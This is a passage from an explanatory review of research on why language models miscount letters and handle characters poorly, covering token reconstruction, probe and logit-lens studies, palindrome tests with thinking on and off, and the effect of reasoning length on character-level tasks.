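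If a question would normally contain 20 different tokens and 15 of them appeared among the matches, *R* would be 75%. On the science questions, the models rebuilt many of the usual tokens from their letters. The highest *R* in any layer was 96.8% for Gemma, 69.9% for Llama and 53.8% for Qwen.

The models also used these rebuilt tokens. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed them from the models' internal activity starting at an early layer, but removing them only in later layers had little effect. In another experiment, the researchers blocked attention between the letters of each token in the first five layers, and the models rebuilt fewer tokens.

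This could explain why Xu and Ma saw no benefit from separate letters. If a model turns s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y back into "strawberry" in its early layers, its later layers may process the word much as if it had been given in ordinary tokens, so separating the letters would not help the model count them.

It could also help explain why Zhang and colleagues got a different result. A random string of a's and b's is not a familiar word, so the model has less to rebuild. The same may be true of Larni and colleagues' random strings. A model that counts in steps can also return to the individual letters as it writes each new total.

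This explanation is untested because Yang and colleagues studied question answering, not counting. After a model rebuilds a word, the letters may still be available elsewhere in its internal activity. Recovery scores also do not fully predict how well a model copes with separate letters. Qwen had the lowest score of the three models but lost the least accuracy on the science questions.

Researchers could test whether rebuilding a word from its letters interferes with counting them. They could give a model separate letters in a counting task and block attention between letters of the same word in the early layers. If rebuilding the word interferes, direct counting should improve. If accuracy falls, the model may need attention between the letters to count. Running the same test on random strings would show whether the effect depends on recognising a word.

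### Several encodings of one word

The same word can be split into different tokens, as "strawberry" is with and without a space before it, so a model has to learn that these token sequences contain the same letters.

In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) looked for cases where a model fails to treat such sequences as the same word. They put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and told open models from four families to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes wrote the original word again with different tokens, so a reader would see no change. The researchers call these phantom edits.

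For Gemma 3 4B, about 72% of phantom edits replaced one token with another, often because one version included a space and the other did not. In about 20%, the model wrote the word with more tokens than before. For example, it might write "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable" instead of as one token.

Ayoobi and colleagues interpret phantom edits as a sign that the models mistook a change of tokens for a change of words. Many phantom edits may have a simpler explanation. A word directly after an opening bracket has no space before it, but a model that copies the word without the bracket will normally use the version that includes a space. The token number would then change even if the model had simply failed to replace the word.

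The researchers also prevented the models from writing the tokens that had produced phantom edits. Phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5% of attempts, and most models left fewer words unchanged. This does not show why the models had written the original words, because blocking those tokens would push a model towards another word whatever the cause.

The study raises the possibility that a model might have learned the spelling of "strawberry" as one token but miscount its letters when the word is split into several tokens, or the other way round. The CharBench correlations cannot test this. A word's encoding can also change during a step-by-step answer, for instance when the model copies it from inside quotation marks and puts it after a space. Ayoobi and colleagues did not test counting, and they leave the effect on step-by-step reasoning to future work.

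A direct test would change only how the word is split into tokens. If a model counted three r's with one split and two with another, the split would have caused the difference. Testing both direct and step-by-step answers would show whether spelling out the word removes that difference.

### Recent models

Larni and colleagues' results show that smaller models have become much better at counting letters. With four demonstrations and thinking mode, Qwen3.6 27B gave the correct length for all 200 English words and all 200 random strings. The other four models tested in thinking mode got between 92.5% and 96.5% of the English words right. Larger models in the same family were still more accurate. Without thinking mode, accuracy across words and random strings rose from 69.8% for Qwen3.5 2B to 88.0% for the 9B model and 95.8% for the 27B model.

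Recognising a letter is easier still. When asked whether a string contained a particular letter, all five models in thinking mode were right at least 98% of the time. This fits Fu and colleagues' earlier finding that models can usually identify which letters are present, even when they miscount them.

SyntaxBench does not include the largest models or commercial models such as Claude and Gemini. Word length alone should not cause errors in these models, since the recent Claude and Gemini models that Dai and Fan tested could count rows of identical letters far longer than any ordinary word. An altered spelling is a harder test because the model has to count the letters it is given instead of recalling the usual word. Altered spellings still caused errors in the most advanced models of November 2025.

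A program counts letters more reliably than a language model does. In Xu and Ma's experiments, models specialised in programming made mistakes when they answered in ordinary language, but the Python programs they wrote on request counted the letters perfectly. A program works with the actual characters, so the model does not have to spell the word or keep the tally itself.

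## Letter counts inside the model that do not reach the answer

A model that miscounts letters may have failed to compute the right number, or it may have computed it internally and then written a different one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) argues that models often compute the right count and then suppress it in their last layers. The study covered direct answers from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

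### Answers close to chance

The researchers gave each model 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as its answer. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Most models scored close to that, and the versions trained to follow instructions reached about 40%.

The original Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to most prompts, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts regardless of the word. Always answering "1" scores poorly here only because the counts were balanced, unlike those in Xu and Ma's test.

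### Reading the count with a probe

Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe, or small classifier, for each letter and layer. A layer's activity at each token is a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds them up to get a score for each possible count, and picks the count with the highest score. They tested the probes on words that were not in the probes' training data.

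In Qwen2.5 3B, the probes predicted the letter count within a single token with over 90% accuracy in the early layers. For the whole word, their accuracy was over 80% at the word's last token but below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The other models' probes also exceeded 80% at the word's last token in most layers. The probes could read the count whether or not the model answered correctly.

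These figures are not directly comparable with the models' 33%. The probes also had to recognise words without the letter, and they covered a higher count only if at least 1,000 words had that count. For a rare letter such as q, the choice was probably between zero and one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Following the answer through the layers

A model normally turns its activity into token probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final calculation to the activity in earlier layers, to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped there. Datta and colleagues used it to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the right count.

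Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's activity separately. The table shows roughly how many percentage points each part lowered the probability of the right count, averaged over about 100 wrong answers per model.

| Part of the model | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer, MLP | 4 | negligible |
| Last layer, attention | 9 | 0.2 |
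| Last layer, MLP | 8 | 7.5 |

In Qwen, the last two layers favoured "1". In Llama, nearly all of the shift came from the last MLP. The results varied a lot between prompts. According to the paper, Qwen's final layer raised the probability of its usual answer by about 30 points. This is more than the 17 in the table, perhaps because some of that probability came from tokens other than the right count.

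The average covers only wrong answers, so the wrong count always ends up more probable than the right one. If both counts have tiny probabilities in the early layers, a gap must open between them in some later layer, even if the right count was never the more probable of the two. Datta and colleagues do not report how often the right count was more probable at any layer.

Qwen's wrong answers were mostly "1", so the right count in these prompts was usually 2 or 3. A part of the model that pushes towards "1" on every prompt would look as if it suppressed the right answer. The same push would help on words that contain the letter once. To distinguish a general preference for "1" from suppression of the right count, the researchers would need to include the prompts that the model answered correctly.

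### Copying activity between prompts

Activation patching tests whether a part of the model influences the answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts with different answers, such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of a's in ada is". They then rerun the second prompt, replacing the activity in one part with the activity saved from the first. If the model's output moves towards the first prompt's answer, that part carries information that affects the answer.

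Datta and colleagues measured this movement with a score, Δ, which shows how strongly the model favours the first prompt's right answer over the alternatives:

*restored share* = (Δ after patching − Δ for second prompt) / (Δ for first prompt − Δ for second prompt)

If Δ is 2 for the first prompt and −1 for the second, and patching raises the second value to 0.5, the restored share is 1.5/3, or 50%. A negative share means patching moved the model further from the answer.

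In Qwen2.5 3B, no single layer's attention had a strong or consistent effect, but many layers had small effects, below 5%. One attention head, a unit within a layer's attention, had a negative share of 10% to 15%, which Datta and colleagues take as further evidence of suppression. They place this head in the final layer but label that layer 32, although the model has 36 layers.

The patching experiments used only pairs in which the model already leaned towards the right answer to the first prompt. They therefore show which parts of the model matter when the count has some influence on the answer, but are weaker evidence about what goes wrong when the count has no influence.

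### What the probes may have read

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) makes this general point and treats probe accuracy only as a measure of what can be decoded. The probe may also predict the letter count from something else, such as word length, since a word with three e's is usually longer than a word with one.

Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels, because they had kept training and test words separate. This separation prevents a probe from memorising answers, but a probe that has learned to associate long words with high counts can still use that association on new words.

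Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much such shortcuts matter in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their first set of words, word length alone predicted a letter's count with 43.9% accuracy, against 31.1% for always choosing the most common answer. In 14 of the 16 models, probes at the end of the prompt did not beat the best prediction from the word and requested letter alone.

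Even with the words balanced by length, the requested letter alone still predicted the count 46% of the time, because about half of the questions whose answer was three were about the letter e. The number of repeated letters in the word predicted the count 59% of the time.

The researchers then built a set in which length, repetition and the requested letter were almost no help in predicting the count. The best remaining shortcut, predicting from which letters the word contains, was right 40.4% of the time. With three demonstrations in the prompt, the probes beat it in 14 of 16 models, by up to 25.9 points. Most of the models therefore contained some information about the count itself.

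About half of this extra accuracy remained when the prompt named the word and the letter but did not ask for a count. At least some of the information is therefore present whether or not the task requires it, so "computes the answer" is too strong a description. The probes were only about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers, a far smaller gap than Datta and colleagues' results suggest.

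Late layers can also add information about letters. When the prompt asked for a word's last letter, probes identified that letter more accurately in the second half of the network, and this effect was stronger in larger models. There was no clear similar effect for counting.

### Attempts to repair the answer

If a model has the right count but late layers suppress it, removing the suppression should restore the right answer. Datta and colleagues did not test a repair, but other researchers have tried related ones.

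*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) offers a different explanation, that the model keeps the count in a form its output stage does not use. To score a token, a model compares its final activity with a list of numbers for that token, called a row. Activity that points in the same direction as the row raises the score, and activity at right angles to it has no effect. In Qwen3 8B, the direction that best encoded a count was almost at right angles to the rows for the digits, about as expected by chance.

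Garcia retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. When the model could choose only among those digits, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 49.3% to 98.0%. When it could choose any token, a version of the repair trained for that setting reached 57.7%. In a related task, counting objects named in a passage, the repaired model got nothing right when it wrote freely. Extra training of the attention layers worked better, and the model then wrote the right letter count in 51.2% of cases.

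The 98.0% is less direct evidence than it seems, because training nine rows to pick a digit from the final activity is much the same as training a probe and using it as the model's output. The result shows that the last layers had not erased the information, but the newly trained rows may have learned to work out the count from it, possibly with help from word length.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked models to count how often a word such as "apple" appeared in a list. For ten repetitions, Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, although a probe could read the right count in every layer after the first stage. Under the logit lens, the 8 seemed to come from one late MLP, so Venkatesh tried removing it.

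Switching off that MLP did not produce the right answer at any of the six list lengths tested. For 8 words, the model's answer changed from the correct 8 to 7. For 9 to 11 words it still answered 8, and for 12 and 15 it answered 16. In Llama 3.2 3B, Venkatesh replaced a late MLP's output with its average output on lists of different words. The model then answered correctly for 8, 9 and 11 words, but not for 10, 12 or 15. The late MLPs clearly influenced the answer, but they were not simply overriding a correct one.

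Ait Hou and colleagues found much the same when models counted the items in a list. When a model answered wrongly, their probes could still recover the true count from inside it 85% to 96% of the time. Reversing the sign of a late MLP's output and halving it corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In Qwen, the same change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

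A fix for letter counting should be judged by both the answers it corrects and the ones it makes wrong. If Qwen's last layers only push the answer towards "1", weakening them should correct some answers for words where the letter appears two or three times, but introduce errors for some words where it appears once. If the layers suppress whichever count is right, weakening them should improve answers for all three counts.

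### Familiar words and random letters

Probes can read letters better in some texts than in others. In *SUBTOKENTEST*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to predict how often each character occurred in a string, using the model's activity at the string's last token. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged so that rare counts matter as much as common ones. As a baseline, the same probes trained on shuffled answers scored about 0.16.

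The real probes did much better than this, and their scores rose sharply in the first two or three layers. They read characters best in normal words and special symbols, less well in misspelled words and worst in random letters. The model has probably learned the spelling of familiar words and has to assemble unfamiliar strings from less informative pieces.

The models' answers do not always follow this order. Larni and colleagues found that models usually gave a random string's total length more accurately than an English word's. They tested a different task on mostly newer models, so the results do not contradict each other. But when a string's letters are harder for a probe to read, its length is not necessarily harder for a model to give correctly.

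### A character count that the model uses

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, keeps a character count that does affect what it writes. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how it continues text with lines of limited width, as in old emails and source code. The model has to break each line before a word that would not fit. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

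The calculation has several steps:

- **Characters so far.** Attention heads in the first two layers combine the number of tokens since the last line break with their average length, about four characters, and correct for longer or shorter tokens.
- **Space left.** Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines.
- **Next word.** Later layers combine the space left with the length of the word the model is about to write, and favour a line break if the word is too long.

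In one example, a line had reached 42 characters in text wrapped at 50. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters, including its space and full stop, so the model broke the line. When the researchers replaced the activity representing 42 with the average activity for other counts, it changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the activity that represents the count had a large effect only where a line break should come next.

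These experiments show that the model uses the count, which a probe alone could not show. But the count is approximate, and probes for it had a typical error of about five characters. That is often accurate enough to decide where to end a line, but not to count the r's in "strawberry". Line breaking also needs only the total number of characters, which the model can estimate from the lengths of its tokens without using their spelling. Line breaks are also common in training text, so a model gets far more training on them than on questions about single letters.

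### Direct answers and written steps

Datta and colleagues' prompts did not let the model write out steps, so their results bear on why a model might need to. If its last layers favour "1" whatever the word, writing out the letters and a running count gives it more to base its answer on. In Garcia's tests with a chat format, Qwen3 8B's first token was the right digit for only 22% of 300 counting prompts, but the model reached 91% when it could write more. Part of this difference is because the model tends to begin with the marker that opens its reasoning instead of a digit.

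The study does not explain why steps fail, for example when a model skips a letter or writes a different total from the one it reached. Researchers could study these errors with the same tools, by training a probe on the model's activity just before it writes each running total. Suppose the model writes 2 when the correct total is 3. If the probe reads 3, the late layers are a likely source of the error, but if it reads 2, the model probably lost count earlier.

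## Recognising palindromes with thinking on and off

A palindrome reads the same in both directions, like "level". To check one, a model has to compare the first letter with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Written steps should help with these comparisons, as they do with counting letters. Larni and colleagues included palindromes in SyntaxBench and found that thinking mode helped Qwen3.6 27B only when the prompt contained no demonstrations.

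The model suits this comparison because the same trained network can run with thinking on or off, according to *Qwen3.6-27B*, Alibaba Cloud's April 2026 post announcing it. The test had 800 strings, with 200 each of English palindromes, other English words, random-letter palindromes and other random-letter strings. The model had to answer yes or no to whether each string was a palindrome. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the net change in the number of strings answered correctly, calculated from those percentages.

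| Demonstrations | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Net change in strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 | +29 |
| One | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 | −64 |
| Four | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 | −53 |

The best results in the two modes were almost the same. The model got 764 strings right with thinking on and no demonstrations, and 762 with thinking off and four demonstrations.

### The missed palindromes

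With four demonstrations, the drop in accuracy came entirely from true palindromes. The model recognised 90.75% of them with thinking off and 77.25% with thinking on, so the number it missed rose from 37 to 91. It made one mistake on the 400 other strings with thinking off and none with thinking on.

Familiarity with the words made little difference. Thinking cost a net 25 strings among the English words and 28 among the random letters.

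Mistakes in the written steps could produce this pattern. If a model leaves out a letter when it writes "level" backwards, the two versions no longer match and it will answer no. A mistake in reversing an ordinary word will rarely make the two versions match. But some models also tend to answer no in general, which would produce the same pattern. Without demonstrations, Qwen3.5 2B, which ran only with thinking off, correctly classified 43.0% of the English palindromes and 96.5% of the other English words.

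### McNemar's test

Both modes answered the same 800 strings, so the researchers could compare them string by string. They used McNemar's test, which ignores every string that both modes got right or both got wrong, because such a string gives no reason to prefer either mode. Let *b* be the number of strings that the model got right only with thinking off, and *c* the number it got right only with thinking on. If the modes were equally good, *b* and *c* should be about equal, like heads and tails. The test measures how far apart they are:

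χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The odds ratio, *b*/*c*, measures the size of the effect. Larni and colleagues report an odds ratio of 27.5 for four demonstrations, but not the counts *b* and *c*. Their percentages imply that *b* − *c* = 53, so *c* must be 2 and *b* must be 55.

| | Right with thinking on | Wrong with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Right with thinking off | 707 | 55 |
| Wrong with thinking off | 2 | 36 |

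One of the two strings that thinking corrected must be the non-palindrome that the model had called a palindrome. So with thinking on, the model missed 55 palindromes it had recognised with thinking off, and recognised one it had missed.

With these counts, χ² is 52²/57, or about 47.4. If the modes were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur 5% of the time, and a value of at least 47.4 would occur far less than once in a billion tests. The result remains significant after the researchers' correction for running many tests.

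These counts separate the answers that thinking spoiled from those it corrected, which the book-title results did not. Thinking spoiled about 7% of the palindrome answers that were right without it and corrected 2 of the 38 that were wrong.

The test rules out luck in the choice of strings but not in the choice of demonstrations, which the researchers drew from a separate pool and appear to have reused for every string. That choice could matter most in the one-demonstration prompt, where the only example shows either a "yes" or a "no".

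Larni and colleagues also point to a fall in Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.905 to 0.773. This only restates the drop in accuracy, because κ always equals twice the accuracy minus one when half of the strings are palindromes. Their program could read all of Qwen's answers, so a formatting problem did not cause the drop.

### Interference from the reasoning text

Larni and colleagues call the effect "reasoning-mode interference". They suggest, but did not test, that the reasoning text adds variation in wording and format before the answer, and that this does more harm than good when a model can already do the task.

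The explanation fits the results with one and four demonstrations but not the result with none, where the model wrote its reasoning and did better. Even if all 36 of its mistakes without demonstrations were on palindromes, it would still have recognised 91% of the palindromes, compared with 77.25% with four demonstrations. Reasoning about palindromes therefore does not fully explain the misses, and the demonstrations must have contributed.

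The researchers caution that, besides the reasoning text, the switch changes the length of the output and the chat template, the fixed layout that software puts around each message. The model therefore reads a slightly different prompt in each mode. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when thinking is off in the earlier Qwen3 models, the software starts the reply with an empty thinking block, and the developers trained the model to answer directly after it. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes the switch as a special token in the opening instructions.

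The temperature may not have been ideal either. It controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, and SyntaxBench used 0, which means none. The developers' notes for the model, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B*, recommend 1.0 for general tasks with thinking on and 0.7 with thinking off. However, the temperature and the switch worked the same way regardless of how many demonstrations there were, so neither can explain by itself why thinking helped without demonstrations and hurt with them.

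### Gemma and DeepSeek

With four demonstrations, Gemma 4 31B scored 93.2% on palindromes whether thinking was on or off. Its scores were also identical in both modes for counting characters, finding a letter in a string and picking the longest string from a list. Larni and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning text added nothing useful on these easy tasks.

Gemma's scores may be identical for a simpler reason: it may have written no reasoning even with thinking switched on, so that both scores came from direct answers. The paper gives its average number of thinking tokens in that setting as zero. However, the software may have failed to record the reasoning. The paper also gives zero for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, when it calculated how many single-letter changes turn one string into another. GPT-OSS probably did reason on that task, because it got 89.0% right and no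 other model got more than 43.0%.

With thinking on, DeepSeek-R1 32B, a smaller version of R1, picked the longest string correctly 99.8% of the time and correctly judged whether a string contains a letter 99.4% of the time. Larni and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking helps when developers have trained a model for it. But the model always reasons, and its "off" setting only stopped the software from tracking the reasoning. In that setting it scored 43.25% on the longest string, but more than a third of its answers across the six tasks were unreadable, so the gap does not measure the benefit of thinking. The two tasks also don't seem to need thinking, since Qwen3.6 27B scored about 98% on both with it off, and Gemma about 99%.

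### Demonstrations without reasoning

Larni and colleagues presented each demonstration as an earlier exchange, with a user's question and the model's reply. They do not print the replies, but the required format had a single field for the result, so the replies probably contained only an answer. With thinking on, the model's context would then contain one or four earlier replies apparently written without reasoning. The model might copy their brevity and check fewer letters before answering. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

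A simple version of this explanation, in which the model just stops reasoning, does not fit the results. If the model had stopped reasoning, it should have done about as well as with thinking off, when it got 95.2% right with four demonstrations, but it did much worse. Either it reasoned carelessly, or it has trouble answering immediately when the empty thinking block is missing.

Replies without reasoning should not be unusual input for Qwen3.6 either. According to its developers' notes, the software normally removes the reasoning from earlier replies as a conversation continues, so the model's input often includes answers alone.

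Results from the other models are mixed. The table gives the percentage of palindrome questions answered correctly with thinking on.

| Model | No demonstrations | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Nemotron Cascade 2 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95.0 | 94.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 95.5 | 81.9 | 88.6 |

At four demonstrations, 14.8% of DeepSeek's requests produced no usable answer, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Nearly all of its remaining answers were correct, so its fall in accuracy gives little support to the hypothesis. GPT-OSS and Nemotron, a model from NVIDIA, improved slightly with demonstrations, so Qwen's result does not hold for every reasoning model.

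Qwen's other scores are more consistent with the hypothesis. With thinking on, its accuracy fell when it was given four demonstrations instead of none, from 100% to 96.5% at picking the longest string and from 37.2% to 29.8% at counting single-letter changes. But its accuracy at counting characters rose slightly, from 99.2% to 100%.

### Demonstrations in other experiments

The closest parallel is *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 models on puzzles from nine collections. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a rule from solved examples and apply it to a new case. The examples showed only questions and answers, even when the model had to reason before answering. On average, models scored 5.1 points higher when they answered directly. In the two collections where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap widened as they increased it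 from 3 to 15.

The researchers suspected that the reasoning text puts too much distance between the examples and the answer. To test this, they had models recite up to eight Shakespeare sonnets, or count down from as high as 400, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer. They also moved the model's reasoning in front of the examples, so that the answer followed the examples directly. Accuracy improved but stayed below that of direct answers. On two collections, models did better after filler than after their own reasoning, so distance was only part of the problem. The models also often stated the wrong rule.

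Neither cause applies easily to palindromes. A model doesn't have to work out the rule from examples, because it already learned the definition in training. Distance could make demonstrations less useful, but it doesn't explain why Qwen did worse with them than without them.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result closer to Qwen's. It says that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the reasoning model's performance, and it advises users to describe the problem and the output format without examples. But examples did help R1 in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where its accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of approval rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. Those examples probably helped by showing where one level ends and the next begins, whereas a model learns little from an example of a palindrome beyond the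 format of the answer.

Demonstrations that include reasoning can also do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a question about arranging the digits 1 to 8 to make a number divisible by 22. The demonstration used the same digits for a different purpose, and the model copied its method of splitting them into two groups with sums of about 18, ignoring what divisibility requires. A demonstration about palindromes might mislead a model through a similar surface resemblance, even if it included every step.

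Demonstrations also harm models without a thinking mode. Xu and Ma found that adding them greatly lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and most of the open models on two of their four spelling tasks. Even with thinking off, Qwen lost two points from its first demonstration, compared with almost fourteen with thinking on.

Larni and colleagues saved the reasoning text that the models returned separately, so they could first check whether Qwen's reasoning became shorter when they added demonstrations. They could also look for palindromes that the model recognised in its reasoning but rejected in its answer. A direct test of the hypothesis would compare the same four demonstrations with and without written reasoning. Qwen3.6 has an option to keep the reasoning from earlier replies, and its developers trained it to use that text. If accuracy recovered when the demonstrations included reasoning, the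 lack of reasoning would be the likely cause of the drop. Changing the mix of "yes" and "no" examples would show whether the demonstrations had instead made the model more likely to say no.

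## Converting text character by character with longer reasoning

A palindrome question needs only a yes or no, but many practical tasks require every character to be right. Hou and colleagues collected ten such tasks in SubTokenTest, a benchmark with 1,700 items. Models must reconstruct text from a log of keystrokes, encode and decode ciphers, convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences, restore words disguised with look-alike characters and mask digits in card numbers. They must also align tables, read tree diagrams and game maps, find winning lines in Gomoku (five in a row) and spot differences between two grids of symbols.

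In one DNA task, the model writes the complementary sequence by swapping A with T and C with G:

| | |
|---|---|
| Input | GTAGTCGTGTGGTATTTTCG |
| Correct output | CATCAGCACACCATAAAAGC |

Each letter of the output can be worked out independently of the others, so the model doesn't have to keep a running total. It still has to identify the letters in its tokens and track its position in a run of repeated letters such as TTTT.

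### Large models

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3 answers without a separate thinking phase, while R1 reasons at length first. OpenAI's o4-mini ran at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 |
| Biological sequences | 77 | 85 | 86 | 98 |
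| Sokoban maps | 79 | 99 | 74 | 89 |
| Gomoku, diagonal lines | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 |
| Aligning tables | 41 | 24 | 34 | 59 |

Reasoning helped on every task here except aligning tables, where R1 did worse than V3. Across the keystroke tasks, R1 wrote an average of 2,102 tokens per answer, compared with 21 for V3. Because 21 tokens leave almost no room for steps, V3's 0% measures its direct answers, not how it would have done if asked to work through the log.

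The two o4-mini columns are a cleaner comparison because the model is the same. On diagonal Gomoku boards, high effort more than doubled accuracy and used 15,259 tokens per answer instead of 2,310. On keystrokes, it nearly tripled the tokens but raised accuracy by only one to three points.

Hou and colleagues print a decoding example with a faulty reference answer. The log is "risinxg", two backspaces, "ngchixna", two backspaces, "na". Following the instructions to delete one letter per backspace gives "risinngchixna", but the expected answer is "risingchina". The reasoning models scored between 94% and 100% on this task, so either few test items had this fault or the models output the intended words instead of following the instructions.

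### Smaller models

Hou and colleagues also compared two Qwen2.5 models with distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained to reason in the manner of R1.

| Task | Qwen 7B | Distilled 7B | Qwen 32B | Distilled 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban maps | 29 | 11 | 37 | 69 |
| FrozenLake maps | 33 | 18 | 47 | 80 |
| Gomoku, diagonal lines | 30 | 16 | 35 | 27 |
| Encoding keystrokes | 2 | 0 | 13 | 42 |

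Hou and colleagues conclude that the distilled 7B model usually does worse than its "non-reasoning base model", because long reasoning adds noise when a small model can't keep track of characters. However, the Qwen 7B model in the table is the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the distilled model's base was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics. The distilled model may therefore already have been worse at reading maps before it learned to reason at length.

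The 32B pair is better matched because both models descend from Qwen2.5-32B. In that pair, the distilled model did much better on maps and somewhat worse on Gomoku. Switching thinking on and off in a single model, as Larni and colleagues did with palindromes, avoids comparing different base models.

The detailed Sokoban scores also weaken the case that reasoning hurt the 7B model. The whole drop came from one of the test's four kinds of question, which asked what object was at a given position. The Qwen model got 96% of these right and the distilled model got 0%. The distilled model did better on questions that asked for a given object's position, with 36% against the Qwen model's 12%. The two models tied on the other two kinds.

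Sokoban maps contain only a few kinds of object, so even a model that guessed should sometimes name the right one. A score of exactly zero suggests a consistent fault, perhaps answers in a form that the scoring program rejected. The Gomoku scores are also hard to interpret. The possible answers are a win for White, a win for Black or no winner, so guessing would be right about a third of the time if the three were equally common. Qwen's 30% is therefore no evidence that it could read the board. The distilled model's 16% may include answers that the program counted as wrong because they lacked the required tags.

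### Setting the length of the reasoning

To test the effect of reasoning length directly, Hou and colleagues gave the distilled 7B model biological sequences of 20 units and fixed its reasoning at seven lengths from 256 to 16,384 tokens. If the model started to end its reasoning early, the software inserted "Wait" to make it continue. If the model reached the limit, the software cut off the reasoning and made it answer.

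They scored each answer by its similarity to the correct string:

*similarity* = 1 − (edits needed) / (length of the longer string)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one letter. Similarity rose between 256 and 512 tokens, levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048, and then fell substantially.

Three printed answers show what went wrong at different lengths.

The model had to convert the DNA sequence shown above. The software cut off its reasoning at 256 tokens, when it had reached only the third letter. In its answer, it got only nine of the 20 letters right, including the first four.

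At 1,024 tokens, the model converted a protein sequence from three-letter codes to single letters and began checking each conversion. Its answer still left out a P near the end and added a C, which gives a similarity of 0.9.

At 8,192 tokens, the model wrote the correct complement of an RNA sequence in its reasoning, then kept checking. It considered reversing the sequence, decided against it, and later copied the input again with an extra "UG" at the front. Its final answer began with "AC", the complement of those two letters. It also had two extra letters at the end and one wrong letter in the middle. Correcting this 24-letter answer takes five edits, so its similarity is 1 − 5/24, or 0.79.

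In the last case, the model had already applied the pairing rule correctly, but it miscopied the input while rechecking and got the answer wrong. Models miscounted letters in a similar way after miscopying a word.

### Forced and freely chosen length

Similarity rises and then falls for different reasons. At 256 tokens, the model often has to answer before it has finished. At 8,192 tokens, it has probably finished much earlier and has to go back over its answer. In the main test, the same model wrote an average of 2,247 tokens on biological sequences when it could stop on its own. Those sequences varied in length, so the comparison is rough, but the decline seems to begin near the point where the model would normally stop.

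"Wait" adds length, but it may also prompt the model to look for a mistake that isn't there, because the word often comes before a correction in ordinary writing. The falling part of the curve therefore shows that forced rechecking can harm a correct answer, but not that the model would do worse on problems where it chose to write 8,192 tokens.

Hou and colleagues took their method from *Does Thinking More always Help?*, in which Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found the same rise and fall on mathematics with three distilled models, including this one. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980.

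Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, separately examined cutting answers off at a length limit and prolonging them by adding "Wait". Accuracy rose with length mainly because a higher limit cut fewer answers short. Adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects. Some models switched back and forth between right and wrong answers, while others hardly changed. For example, the distilled 32B model kept 98.9% of its answers after the first "Wait", and its accuracy on competition problems stayed at 77.8%.

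*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that forcing the distilled 7B model to continue with "Wait" lowered its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 54.4% to 50.1%. When the software instead periodically cleared the context, keeping only the question and the latest part of the reasoning, the model could reason for much longer and its accuracy rose to 64.1%. Length alone therefore does not explain the decline under "Wait", at least in mathematics.

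Models can also do much better with a higher token limit, even when they don't have to use it. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested Qwen3.5 4B on AIME problems. Its accuracy was 9.2% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 78.8% with 64,000. At the lower limit, the software cut off 95% of its answers, so much of the gain came from letting the model finish.

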